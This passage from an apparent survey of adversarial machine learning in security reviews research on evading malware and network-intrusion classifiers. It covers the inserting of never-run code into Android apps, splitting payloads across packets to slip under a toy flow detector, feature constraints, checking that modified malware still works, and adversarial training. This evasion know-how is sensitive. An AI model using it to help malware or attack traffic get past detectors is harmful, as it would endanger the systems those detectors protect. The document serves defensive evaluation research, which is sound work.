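Pierazzi and colleagues did this for Android malware on a large scale. They attacked two classifiers. DREBIN, from 2014, records which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses, and adds up their weights. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more components. The researchers used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, counting an app as benign if no antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged it and as malicious if at least four had. They trained on a random 66% of the apps and tested on the rest.

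The simulated attacker knew everything about the classifier and could only add code. The attack program collected working pieces of code from benign apps, estimated the side effects of each piece by inserting it into a nearly empty app, and copied the most useful pieces into the malware. It placed the new code behind conditions that are always false, so the code never ran and could not disturb the malicious functions. The researchers allowed each piece to add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. The modified app only had to cross the decision threshold in one setting, but had to look as benign as a typical benign app in the other.

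| Target | Required result | Detected malware before the attack | Apps modified without a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just below the threshold | 5,330 | 89.5% |
| DREBIN | Typical benign score | 5,330 | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 4,108 | 80.4% |
| Sec-SVM | Typical benign score | 4,108 | 73.3% |

Every app that the program managed to modify got past its target, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate. This rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis tool failed. The last column shows the success rates as percentages of all originally detected apps. The researchers argue that the failures came from bugs in a research prototype and do not limit the attack in theory. This is reasonable, but some failures involved large apps, so a better tool might still fail on some of them. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about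 33 minutes.

The main evidence that the malware still worked is the design of the edits. The researchers also installed and started each modified app on an emulator, but they call this a smoke test because it could not explore everything an app does. The result applies to classifiers that analyse a file without running it. A detector that monitors a running app would record the same behaviour as before, because the added code never executes.

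### Constraints written on features

Running all configurations of the Android experiment took about a month. Many researchers avoid such work by changing feature vectors directly and adding rules meant to keep the vectors realistic. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) divides such rules for network traffic into four types.

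| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutability | Some features must keep their original value | The protocol, the service and the connection state |
| Value | Each feature must have a possible value of the right kind | A packet's time-to-live field cannot exceed 255, and a flow has exactly one protocol |
| Dependency | Linked features must agree | The average gap must match the duration and packet count |
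| Distribution | Changed features must keep roughly the same mean and spread | Packet sizes across the changed flows |

These rules are not equally binding. A time-to-live value of 257 is impossible because the field cannot hold a number that large. A distribution rule describes what is usual, and an attacker who breaks it may still have a working attack. The paper is also unclear about which distribution the attacker should imitate. It recommends looking like benign traffic, but its formulas keep the mean and standard deviation of the changed feature close to those of the original. The dependency rules have a similar weakness where they preserve linear relationships that the authors estimated from data. Such a relationship may describe the recorded traffic well even if an attacker sending new traffic does not have to follow it.

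Alhussien and colleagues tested the constraints on two public datasets with three attacks. On UNSW-NB15, the constraints cut the success rate of Carlini-Wagner, an attack that uses the model's gradients, from 99.3% to 42.2%. The success rate of DeepFool, another gradient attack, fell to almost zero on UNSW-NB15, but on IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from household devices, it fell from 95% to 34%.

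These figures may underestimate how many evasive flows exist within the constraints, because the method first computes an unconstrained attack and then corrects it one rule at a time. The corrections can undo the changes that fooled the model, which the paper suggests happened to DeepFool. They can also leave rules broken, since correcting for one may violate another. After this procedure, only 81% of the DeepFool vectors and 76% of the Carlini-Wagner vectors counted as valid traffic, which the paper attributes to outliers in the data and disturbed relationships between features. An attacker who takes the rules into account from the start should do better.

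### Changing linked features together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, build the dependencies into the search itself. Their program groups linked features into *families* and chooses a representative feature for each. It then repeats these steps until the classifier changes its answer or a limit on the number of attempts is reached:

1. It computes the gradient for all features the attacker may change and selects the one with the largest value.
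2. If this feature belongs to a family, the program moves the family's representative along its gradient and recalculates the other members from their formulas.
3. If the new vector is too far from the original, the program halves the step until the whole family fits within the permitted distance.
4. If the selected feature belongs to no family, the program changes it alone and returns the vector to the permitted distance if necessary.

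The password-guessing flow from earlier has 14 packets, a duration of 2.6 seconds and an average gap of 0.2 seconds. If duration is the representative and the gradient favours longer flows, the first step might double the duration to 5.2 seconds, which makes the average gap 0.4 seconds. If that change exceeds the permitted distance, the program tries a duration of 3.9 seconds and a gap of 0.3 seconds. Plain PGD might have lengthened the duration and shortened the gap at the same time.

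FENCE supports ranges, ratios between two features, sums, quotients, and the rule that an average must lie between the minimum and the maximum. It converts the evasive vector it finds into raw data. Chernikova and Oprea applied the method to a detector of botnet traffic and one of malicious internet domains. As few as 12 additional network connections could change the botnet detector's verdict from malicious to benign.

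The method is said to guarantee feasible vectors by design, but the guarantee depends on rules that someone has to write for each application. Suppose a rule requires only that the average packet size lie between the smallest and the largest. For a flow of three packets, the smallest of 40 bytes and the largest of 100, that rule would allow an average of 95 bytes. No such flow exists, because the third packet must have between 40 and 100 bytes, which puts the average between 60 and 80.

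### Freezing what the attacker cannot set

A tester can forbid changes to features outside the attacker's control instead of modelling every dependency. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) does this for an attacker who controls the sending end of a connection. The sender directly controls some features, such as the number of bytes sent, indirectly influences others, such as connection rates, and cannot control the rest, such as the number of bytes returned. The attack changes only the first group, which contains 20 of 41 features in NSL-KDD, an old benchmark, and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022, which records traffic from connected devices.

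The targets were seven language models that received each flow as a short text and classified it. Li computed the changes on a separate tree ensemble and never queried the targets. Averaged over the models, the share of correctly classified attack flows that received a wrong label after the changes ranged from 39% on NSL-KDD to 78% on CIC-IDS-2018. These figures probably overstate evasion because the formula counts any wrong label as a success. For example, it counts a denial-of-service flow that a model labels as a probe, although a security team would still get an alarm.

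Freezing the features in the other two groups ensures that no attack succeeds by changing them. For example, an attacker cannot succeed in this test by changing the remote server's reply. Li reports a violation rate of 0% and correctly calls it a check on the program, since the attack could not have changed the frozen features.

Li notes that the method does not ensure that values have the right type, that dependent features agree, or that the changed traffic still carries out the attack. It could produce fractions for features that must be whole numbers, such as packet counts. When Li rounded these values on NSL-KDD, success fell by 3.6% for changes of up to 5% of a feature's range, and by 22% to 26% for changes of 15% or more. Part of the success of the larger changes had therefore depended on impossible values.

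Freezing a feature can make it contradict others. On the dataset UNSW-NB15, Li's attacker may change the number of bytes sent but not the sender's load in bits per second. Sending more bytes at the same load takes longer, so unless the duration increases by exactly the right amount, the vector describes no real traffic. A real sender would change the number of bytes, and the load would change as a result. Li therefore describes the results as closer to an attacker's real capabilities than unconstrained attacks, but not equivalent to sending the traffic.

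### Checking that the attack still works

To go beyond vectors, a tester needs evidence that the changed object functions. Researchers obtain it in four main ways.

| Method | Evidence it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The edits belong to a kind that should not affect behaviour | Bugs in the editing tool, or a program that checks its own file for changes |
| Test suite | Both versions give the same results for chosen inputs | Behaviour that no test triggers |
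| Sandbox run | The changed program shows the same activity in an isolated machine | Behaviour that the program hides there, and differences due to chance |
| Traffic replay | Real packets produce the feature vector that reaches the classifier | Whether a live server would respond as the attacker needs |

Appending unused bytes to the end of a Windows program preserves its function by construction. Researchers who altered PDF malware ran the results in a sandbox and checked that the malicious network activity was still there. Replaying recorded packets lets a tester recompute all their features, including the side effects, but the recorded replies came from the original session. To learn whether a slower or padded password attack still works, the tester has to run it against a live server they control.

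Sandbox evidence is hard to interpret because malware often behaves differently from one run to the next. It may wait, choose a path at random or depend on a server that is sometimes offline. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in an attack on neural networks that classify a program by the sequence of system functions it calls while running. The attack adds harmless calls and keeps the original ones, so the added code has to execute, unlike the code in the Android experiment.

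Digregorio and colleagues ran each original and each modified program five times. They counted the behaviour as preserved if every call that appeared with the same parameters in all five runs of the original also appeared with those parameters in at least one run of the modified version. They found it preserved in 89% of cases. An earlier study of the same kind of attack reported 100% but did not run the programs repeatedly.

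The paper gives 89% as a lower bound because some failures may be due to chance. This is unlikely for any single call. A call that occurs independently in half of all runs has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in all five original runs and none of the five modified ones. But many such calls, or a change in conditions between the two sets of runs, could still produce a noticeable number of false failures. For instance, if a control server went offline after the first five runs, every modified program that depended on it would seem broken.

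The test can also pass a program whose attack no longer works. Suppose the original always opens a file, reads it and sends the contents. One run of the modified version opens and reads the file but sends nothing, and another opens it and sends data without reading the file. Together the two runs contain all three calls, so the program passes although neither run completed the theft. A program that detects the sandbox and does almost nothing can also pass, because both versions make the same few calls at the start. Digregorio and colleagues ran each sample for up to five minutes and acknowledge that some software shows only limited behaviour under such conditions. The 89% is therefore an estimate that could be too high or too low.

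A control group would make the 89% pass rate among modified programs easier to interpret. The tester could run each unmodified program ten times, treat five of the runs as if they came from a modified version, and apply the same test. If only 90% of unmodified programs passed, the 89% would suggest that the edits broke very few programs. If all of them passed, the edits probably broke about one program in nine.

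Evaluations should also measure evasion and preservation on the same samples, because an attack success rate should count only the modified programs that both evade the detector and keep their behaviour. If 87% evade the detector and 89% keep their behaviour, the share that does both could be anywhere from 76% to 87%.

### Hard cases

A modified file can run normally and still have lost its payload. Ransomware that opens its usual window but no longer encrypts anything would pass a test that only checks whether the program starts. The tester has to identify the action the attacker needs and observe it in both the original and the modified file. If the original never performs this action in the sandbox, perhaps because its server no longer exists, the modified file can't perform it there either. Such samples belong in a separate category, since counting them as preserved or broken would be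 a guess.

Conversely, an attack can still work after its behaviour changes. Data-stealing malware that sends files in a different order fails a strict comparison of call sequences, but the attacker still gets the same files. A password-guessing program slowed to one attempt every ten minutes makes the same calls as before, but it would need 19 years to try a million passwords. Whether that still counts as an attack depends on the goal and time limit in the attacker model, so comparing calls cannot decide it.

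A constraint set that is too loose admits impossible objects and exaggerates the attacker's success, as fractional packet counts did in Li's test. One that is too tight excludes objects that a real attacker could produce and makes the detector look safer than it is. Whether a rule is too loose or too tight depends on the attacker. Alhussien and colleagues let the attacker change the number of bytes the destination returns, which is too loose for the outsider guessing passwords. Li forbids this change, which is too tight for the infected office computer.

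Which error is worse depends on the claim. To show that a detector is vulnerable, a tester should prefer constraints that are too tight, or better still build the object, because any attack that succeeds will also satisfy the true constraints. Constraints that are too loose are better for a claim of robustness, because a proof that no feature-space attack exists does not cover real attacks that the constraints exclude. The first theorem therefore supports such a claim only if $\Omega$ includes every feature change a real attacker could cause. Impossible vectors may still have some use in adversarial training, but they do not count as evasions.

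Testers can check a constraint set before running any attack. If it rejects unmodified flows from the dataset, either the rules are too tight or the records contain errors. Testers can then change some real traffic by hand, for example by adding padding or delays, and extract its features again. A rule that rejects these flows is too tight for an attacker who can make the same changes. Rules that are too loose are harder to find with real traffic, which never contains the impossible vectors they accept. To find them, testers can take a sample of the accepted adversarial vectors and try to produce a real flow for each. Any vector that no real flow can produce points to a missing rule.

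## Why a misclassified feature vector is not yet an attack

In many published evaluations, researchers never try to build the changed object. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park, 2020) notes that many proposed attacks on malware detectors produce a feature vector but no executable program. Researchers who run such experiments often conclude that the detector is vulnerable.

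### The argument

The case against this inference has three premises:

1. Attackers change objects, and the classifier sees only the vector that the feature mapping computes from the changed object.
2. Many vectors belong to no object.
3. Many of the remaining vectors belong only to objects that no longer do the harm the attacker wants.

So a misclassified vector does not show that an attack exists. It does not show that there is none, either.

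The argument does not apply to an attacker who controls the feature mapping. For other attackers, its strength depends on how many feature vectors correspond to no object or only to a harmless one. This varies by domain. For images, for example, vectors with no corresponding object are rare.

Contradictions between features are common in perturbed network flows. Zaro checked eight formulas that link flow features, such as the rule that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. Every unmodified test flow satisfied all eight. After perturbation, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke each formula that involved a changed feature. With the smallest perturbations, the average was still 74% to 81%. These contradictions remained even though Zaro's program had already rounded whole-number features and kept each average between its minimum and maximum.

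Some researchers acknowledge that the misclassified inputs in their own tests would not work as attacks. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports gradient attacks on detectors of traffic from connected devices and says that all of them "will still result in broken network packet samples". The paper gives this as a reason not to worry about attackers who adapt to the classifier's answers. But a real attacker has no use for broken packets and would look for changes that keep them intact. The attacks in the paper did not try to find such changes.

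### A toy flow detector

Consider a detector that sees three features of a flow: the number of packets $N$, the payload bytes $B$, and the mean payload per packet $m$. The payload is the content that packets carry, without their addressing information. The detector raises an alarm when the score

$$s = 0.05m - 0.1N + 0.002B - 4$$

is positive. An attacker sends a malicious command of 1,000 bytes in 10 packets, so $m$ is 100 and the score is $5 - 1 + 2 - 4 = 2$. The whole command has to arrive, but the receiving program accepts it in any number of packets and ignores dummy packets.

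An attack that treats the features as independent might lower $B$ to 900 and $m$ to 60. The score falls to −0.2, and there is no alarm. But 900 bytes in ten packets give a mean of 90, so no flow has this vector. A flow with the correct mean would score 1.3. If the attacker sends only 600 bytes in ten packets, the mean is 60 and the score is −0.8, but the flow leaves out 400 bytes of the command.

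Suppose the attacker instead keeps the full command and adds $k$ dummy packets of 60 bytes each to bring down the mean. Then $N = 10 + k$, $B = 1000 + 60k$, and $m$ is $B/N$. Substituting these values gives

$$s = \frac{20}{10+k} + 0.02k,$$

which is never negative. Each dummy packet lowers the score by 0.1 through the packet count but raises it by 0.12 through its 60 bytes, and the falling mean cannot make up the difference. The best choice is 22 dummy packets, with a score of 1.07. Splitting the same 1,000 bytes over more packets works better, because it lowers the mean without adding any bytes. With 15 packets the score is about −0.17, so the command arrives and the detector stays silent.

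| Flow or vector | $N$ | $B$ | $m$ | Score | Every feature within 40%? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.00 | Yes | Works, alarm |
| Features changed independently | 10 | 900 | 60 | −0.20 | Yes | No such flow |
| Incomplete command | 10 | 600 | 60 | −0.80 | Yes | Attack fails |
| 22 dummy packets | 32 | 2,320 | 72.5 | 1.07 | No | Works, alarm |
| Split over 14 packets | 14 | 1,000 | 71.4 | 0.17 | Yes | Works, alarm |
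| Split over 15 packets | 15 | 1,000 | 66.7 | −0.17 | No | Works, no alarm |

If a tester lets each feature change by up to 40%, the test includes the impossible vector but excludes the 15-packet attack, which raises the packet count by 50%. No working attack within this limit evades the detector. Such an attack has at least 1,000 bytes and at most 14 packets. For real flows, the score rises with bytes and falls with packets, so the lowest score such an attack can get is 0.17, for the 14-packet flow. The test therefore reports an evasion within the limit, where the detector makes no relevant mistake, and misses the real evasion just outside it.

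A developer who trusted this test might respond by rejecting every vector in which $m$ differs from $B/N$. The test would then find no impossible vectors. But the feature mapping always computes $m$ from $B$ and $N$, so the rule would never affect real traffic, and the 15-packet attack would still get through.

### When the new label is correct

A changed feature vector can correspond to a real flow without revealing a weakness in the detector. A denial-of-service attacker tries to overwhelm a server with traffic. If a perturbation lowers the packet rate to that of an ordinary visitor, the changed flow may no longer threaten the server, in which case "benign" is the correct label.

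In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) tested intrusion detectors by applying two popular feature-space attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the resulting misclassifications may occur because the attacks distort the traffic classes themselves, not because the detectors have genuine vulnerabilities. They urge extreme caution about lessons drawn from such attacks, including lessons about adversarial training. They call their results an initial warning, and an experiment with two attacks and one kind of malicious traffic cannot show how common the problem is.

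*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) builds this requirement into its definition of an adversarial example. The definition uses an *oracle*, a procedure that gives the true label. A changed input $x'$ counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier's label changes, the oracle's label stays the same, and $x'$ is close to the original input by the oracle's measure of distance. For a malicious PDF, the oracle can be a virtual machine that opens the file and observes what it does.

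Most earlier definitions left out the oracle. According to Wang and colleagues, they relied on the implicit assumption that a small change almost never alters the true label. This is reasonable for pictures, but in the toy example, removing 400 bytes disables the attack while staying within the 40% limit. The impossible vector has no true label because there is nothing the oracle could run.

### Are unconstrained tests merely cautious?

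Supporters of unconstrained tests might reply that these tests are conservative, because a detector that withstands an attacker with impossible powers will also withstand a real one.

This is correct only if the tested region contains every feasible attack, as the necessary-condition theorem from the previous section requires. A norm ball, meaning all vectors within a fixed distance of the original, may not contain them all, because distance in feature space doesn't measure damage to the attack. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which may change the vector a great deal but leave the malware working. Removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF barely changes the vector but may break the attack.

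Widening the limit does not always help. In the toy example, a limit of 50% would admit the 15-packet attack, but the attacker could also use 20 packets, a change of 100%. A limit of 100% in both directions would also admit a flow with no payload, which any usable detector has to pass, so the test would report an evasion for every detector, good or bad. The next section covers how to choose the norm and the limit.

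The reply partly holds in one of Zaro's results. An exact search on two tree ensembles, a random forest and XGBoost, covered every vector within the limit, including many that no real flow could produce. At a limit of 0.2 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, which lets a typical feature roughly double, the search certified that at least 99.8% of the tested attack flows had no evasive vector against the random forest, and practically all had none against XGBoost. This also covers real attacks within the limit. But an attacker who slows down tenfold may fall outside it, and so may an infected office computer that also controls the replies it receives, since Zaro held the server's side of the traffic fixed.

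### Training on impossible examples

A feature vector that corresponds to no real object can still be useful to a defender. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training a classifier on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take little compute to generate, makes it resistant to realistic ones. They trained some copies of each model with unrealistic attacks and one with a realistic attack, using the same number of examples from each attack, then tested every copy with a realistic attack. The models are now several years old, but the question does not depend on their age.

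| Task | Realistic attack in the test | Robust accuracy without hardening | After unrealistic training | After realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
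| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In the botnet task, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps linked features consistent. None of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints on the traffic features, while all of the FENCE examples did. Even so, training with PGD raised robust accuracy against FENCE from 0% to 100% on Neris, as training with FENCE did, so invalid vectors can still be useful for training. PGD examples also took about an eighth as long to produce as FENCE examples.

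The 100% still needs some qualification. FENCE changes features and sends no traffic, so the test did not attack a running network. FENCE also relies on the model's gradient, and the result would be more convincing if a search that works without gradients failed too. The paper measures performance on unmodified flows by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On Neris, the AUC barely changed after PGD training, from 97.5% to 97.3%. But AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not measure how many false alarms the hardened model raised while it caught every attack. On Rbot, the AUC was only 63.5% even before hardening, where guessing would give 50%.

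For text, training on unrealistic examples helped less. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, replaces characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7% of TextFooler's. On the offensive tweets, training with DeepWordBug produced roughly a quarter of the improvement that training with TextFooler did. Dyrmishi and colleagues then trained with DeepWordBug for up to 20 rounds instead of five, but the improvement still didn't match TextFooler's.

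### The malware result

For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters the program file itself and runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it still works. Retraining the detector on 1,500 unrealistic examples generated by PGD raised robust accuracy against AIMED by only 0.6 percentage points, while retraining on AIMED's examples raised it by 19 points. Using 6,000 PGD examples instead of 1,500 made no visible difference. There is still a strong incentive to use unrealistic examples, because PGD took two thousandths of a second to generate each example and AIMED took about 45 seconds.

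Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, an attack that searches for evasive vectors under written rules. One rule says that the number of imported functions marked as present cannot exceed the program's total number of imports. All the examples MoEvA2 produced satisfied the rules, but training on those examples lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.8%. Meeting the feature constraints was therefore not necessary for training to work in the botnet task, and not enough in the malware task. The constraints still matter when a tester counts evasions, but whether an example meets them does not predict whether it will be useful for training.

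### Direction and aggressiveness

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by two properties of the changes. The *direction* of a change describes which features go up or down and in what proportion. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Aggressiveness* is the distance from the original to the changed example, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. For a botnet flow, that real example is the nearest normal flow that the model classifies as normal. A value of 0.5 means the changed example is half as far from the original as the real example is.

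The toy detector shows why direction could matter. If each feature can change by up to 40%, an attack that moves every feature in the most useful direction raises $N$ to 14 and lowers $B$ to 600 and $m$ to 60. This vector is impossible, because $m$ would have to be 600 divided by 14, or about 43. It scores −1.2, and its direction, measured in percentage changes, has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to that of the real 15-packet attack. If retraining on it had the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0 to just below −1.2, the detector would also catch the 15-packet attack, and the attacker would need 19 packets, but the detector would raise more false alarms. The training example doesn't have to be possible, because the boundary it moves also runs through regions where real flows lie.

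| Task | Cosine similarity to the realistic attack | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On Neris, PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. In the malware task, PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features slightly, while AIMED mainly changed the features for imported functions and byte frequencies, and moved much farther from the original. Training on PGD's examples therefore changed the classifier little in the region that AIMED uses. This is also a practical example of a real attack that lies outside a small ball around the original.

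The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED's average of 42.26 and 629 for MoEvA2's average of 0.02. The two standard deviations appear to be swapped. If so, AIMED's average may come from relatively few files.

The two measures fit the malware failure well but do not fully explain the other results. The two film-review attacks were about as similar in direction as the two attacks on Neris, and closer in aggressiveness, yet training on unrealistic examples helped far less with the reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the text result to coverage, since TextFooler's examples spread over a larger part of the model's internal space than DeepWordBug's. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, with only three tasks to support it.

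The tasks also differed in model and training method. The botnet detector was a neural network trained with PGD examples throughout, whereas the malware detector was a random forest retrained on a fixed set. A random forest has no useful gradient, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network. Poor transfer between the two models could therefore partly explain the weak effect of PGD. It cannot fully explain it, because MoEvA2, which does not use gradients, did no better.

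### Other tests of the same question

Tong and colleagues had already found a similarly mixed pattern for malicious PDF files. Their main realistic attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file and checks in a sandbox that the result is still malicious. They measured the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive version. For two detectors that examine a file's structure, training on altered feature vectors raised this share from 16% to 62% and from 2% to 70%, while training with EvadeML raised it to 96% and 98%. But for a detector based on content and metadata, training on altered feature vectors raised the share to 100% and training with EvadeML to 96%. All three detectors used the same type of model, so the difference came from the choice of features.

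Tong and colleagues largely closed the gap on the structural detectors by preventing the training attack from changing *conserved features*, which an attacker cannot change individually without disabling the malware. One example is the path to a script that runs when the file opens. With this restriction, feature-space training also produced models that withstood several other real attacks, while models trained with EvadeML were vulnerable to them. Training on a realistic attack can therefore be too narrow, because the model learns from only one attacker's methods.

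Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, take the opposite position and argue for training on feasible changes, possibly only on those. They hardened a commercial antivirus product's model, which classifies reports of what a program did in a sandbox. Their attack system learned by trial and error which changes to make, and could choose only changes that leave a valid program. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. They argue that adversarial training biases a model towards particular distortions, so training on impossible ones may reduce its resistance to real ones. Their guarantee covers only the changes they defined, and the fragility of the EvadeML models is a reason to test such a detector against other changes.

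A broader study makes both positions look too general. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) varied the data, features, models and training settings for Android malware detectors. Realistic examples helped preserve accuracy on unmodified apps, but whether they improved robustness depended on the other choices. Training worked better with a small number of mostly non-zero features, provided the model and the training attack suited each other. Bostani and colleagues also found that more adversarial examples can bring a real benefit. This makes Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion that unrealistic examples will never help if they do not help on a small scale look too strong, at least as a general rule for malware detectors.

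All these studies concern training, whereas Zaro examined whether impossible vectors distort the measurement of robustness. It repeated the attacks, recomputing all eight formulas after every step to keep the features consistent. At the largest limit, a query attack left one neural network with a detection rate of 20.7% with the recomputation and 18.7% without it. The rates for a second network were 65.6% and 66.7%, and those for the two tree ensembles stayed above 99%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

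A test full of impossible vectors can therefore give nearly the right rate. But each model was run only five times, and the first network's detection rate under the original attack ranged from 7% to 32%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The tree ensembles had hardly any evasions for a repair to remove. In the experiments by Alhussien and colleagues described earlier, constraints more than halved one attack's success rate. Zaro also acknowledges that satisfying eight formulas does not guarantee that a packet sequence exists, and the repair did not check whether the changed flows still did harm.

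### Where attackers control most features

The argument is weaker when attackers can set most features themselves. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that, by adding useless content, malware authors can modify almost any feature collected without running the program. Removing content is riskier. A misclassified vector that requires only additions is therefore much closer to a working attack than one that requires deletions, though the attacker still has to deal with the side effects.

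Phishers have even more freedom, because they write the page and choose its address. They can add a subdomain or change the length of the URL without disturbing the form that collects passwords. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked classifiers on one phishing dataset and three network datasets, changing each feature independently within an L-infinity limit. They concede that none of their five attacks enforces valid combinations of feature values. They consider this reasonable for phishing, because the attacker controls most of the URL features, but accept that some of the network traffic vectors describe records no real flow could generate.

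Rajhans and Khawarev's results are harder to interpret for network traffic because they turned the names of protocols, services and connection states into numbers, which their attacks could change like any others. A value halfway between the codes for two protocols stands for neither of them, and a real sender cannot produce it. They average a model's accuracy over limits on the size of the changes, from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. Under an attack that tries random changes and keeps the harmful ones, a random forest averaged 0.793 on phishing pages but only 0.184 on the network dataset UNSW-NB15, where accuracy was close to zero once changes could exceed about 0.17 standard deviations. This gap may overstate how much more fragile the network detector is.

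Zaro's random forest still detected 99.7% of attack flows under the strongest attack at a limit of 0.2, when the attacker could change only 42 of 82 features. The two studies also differ in dataset, scaling and decision threshold, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of restricting the features. Zaro suspects, but has not verified, that the trees rely heavily on server replies and control flags, which the attacker could not change in that test.

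Rajhans and Khawarev call their robustness values conservative. As with any unconstrained test, this holds only if the tested region contains the real attacks, which is doubtful even for phishing. They describe their 48 phishing features as binary or ternary. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a limit of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of at most 0.15. A phisher can only change such a feature by a full 1, for example by adding an element to the page, so the tested region contains none of the changes a phisher could make to that feature. A better test would switch such features fully on or off and limit how many may change. A tester could then try to build each page that passes.

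## The perturbation budget: distance, cost and queries

A *perturbation budget* is the stated limit on how much change, cost, time or querying the attacker may use, such as a cap on how many features of a phishing page may change. An attack success rate means little without a stated budget. The kind of budget matters as well as its size. For the toy flow detector, a 40% limit on the change to each feature excluded every working evasion and allowed an impossible one.

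### What a budget can measure

| Budget | What it stands for | When it is the wrong measure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature space | How noticeable or difficult a change is | Features differ in scale or type, or a harmless edit moves the vector a long way |
| Changes to the object, such as bytes altered or packets added | The amount of editing | A thousand changes are as easy as ten |
| Money or labour | What the attacker has to spend | Nobody knows the prices, or one tool spreads the cost over many attacks |
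| Queries | The feedback the attacker needs from the target | The attacker works on a private copy or a surrogate |
| Time | The delay before the attack is ready, or the length of the attack itself | The result mainly reflects the researcher's hardware |

Most researchers define the perturbation budget as a distance. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that propose attacks on models for tabular data, meaning data in columns of different kinds, such as flow records. In 34 of the studies, the attack's objective used an Lp norm, the family that includes L0, L2 and L-infinity. Twelve reported such norms for the examples they generated without discussing what the values meant for plausibility. The review suggests that researchers keep these norms because they fit attacks borrowed from image research and no standard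 alternative exists. Only 19 of the 53 studies focus on cybersecurity, and the review left out papers that only test robustness with existing attacks, so it describes how researchers design attacks better than how companies test detectors.

### One step on different scales

Features need to be on a common scale before distance is measured, so researchers often rescale each one to between 0 and 1 by subtracting its minimum in the dataset and dividing by its range (the maximum minus the minimum). An L-infinity limit of 0.1 then lets each feature change by up to a tenth of its range.

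| Feature | Range in the data | A step of 0.1 after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 0 to 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 bytes |
| Duration | 0 to 120 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Yes-or-no flag | 0 or 1 | A tenth of a flag, which no object can have |

Under this limit, a flow of 3,000 bytes could grow to more than 33,000 times its size, but the attacker could not switch the flag, even if that took only one edit. The limit is therefore far too generous for the byte count and too strict for the flag. The number of bytes it allows also depends on the largest flow in the dataset. If someone adds a single flow of ten billion bytes, a step of 0.1 becomes a billion bytes, and the attack success rate may change even though the attacker can't do anything new.

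Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, divide each change by the feature's standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and take the largest result as the distance:

$$d(x, x') = \max_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

Using the standard deviation instead of the range is usually an improvement, because one extreme record affects the standard deviation less. This change does not help with flags. The standard deviation also measures how much a feature varies in the dataset, which may have little to do with how hard the feature is for an attacker to change.

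Another approach leaves the limit open and looks for the smallest change that works. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write this as

$$\min_{\delta} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le b, \quad y \cdot f(x+\delta) < 0$$

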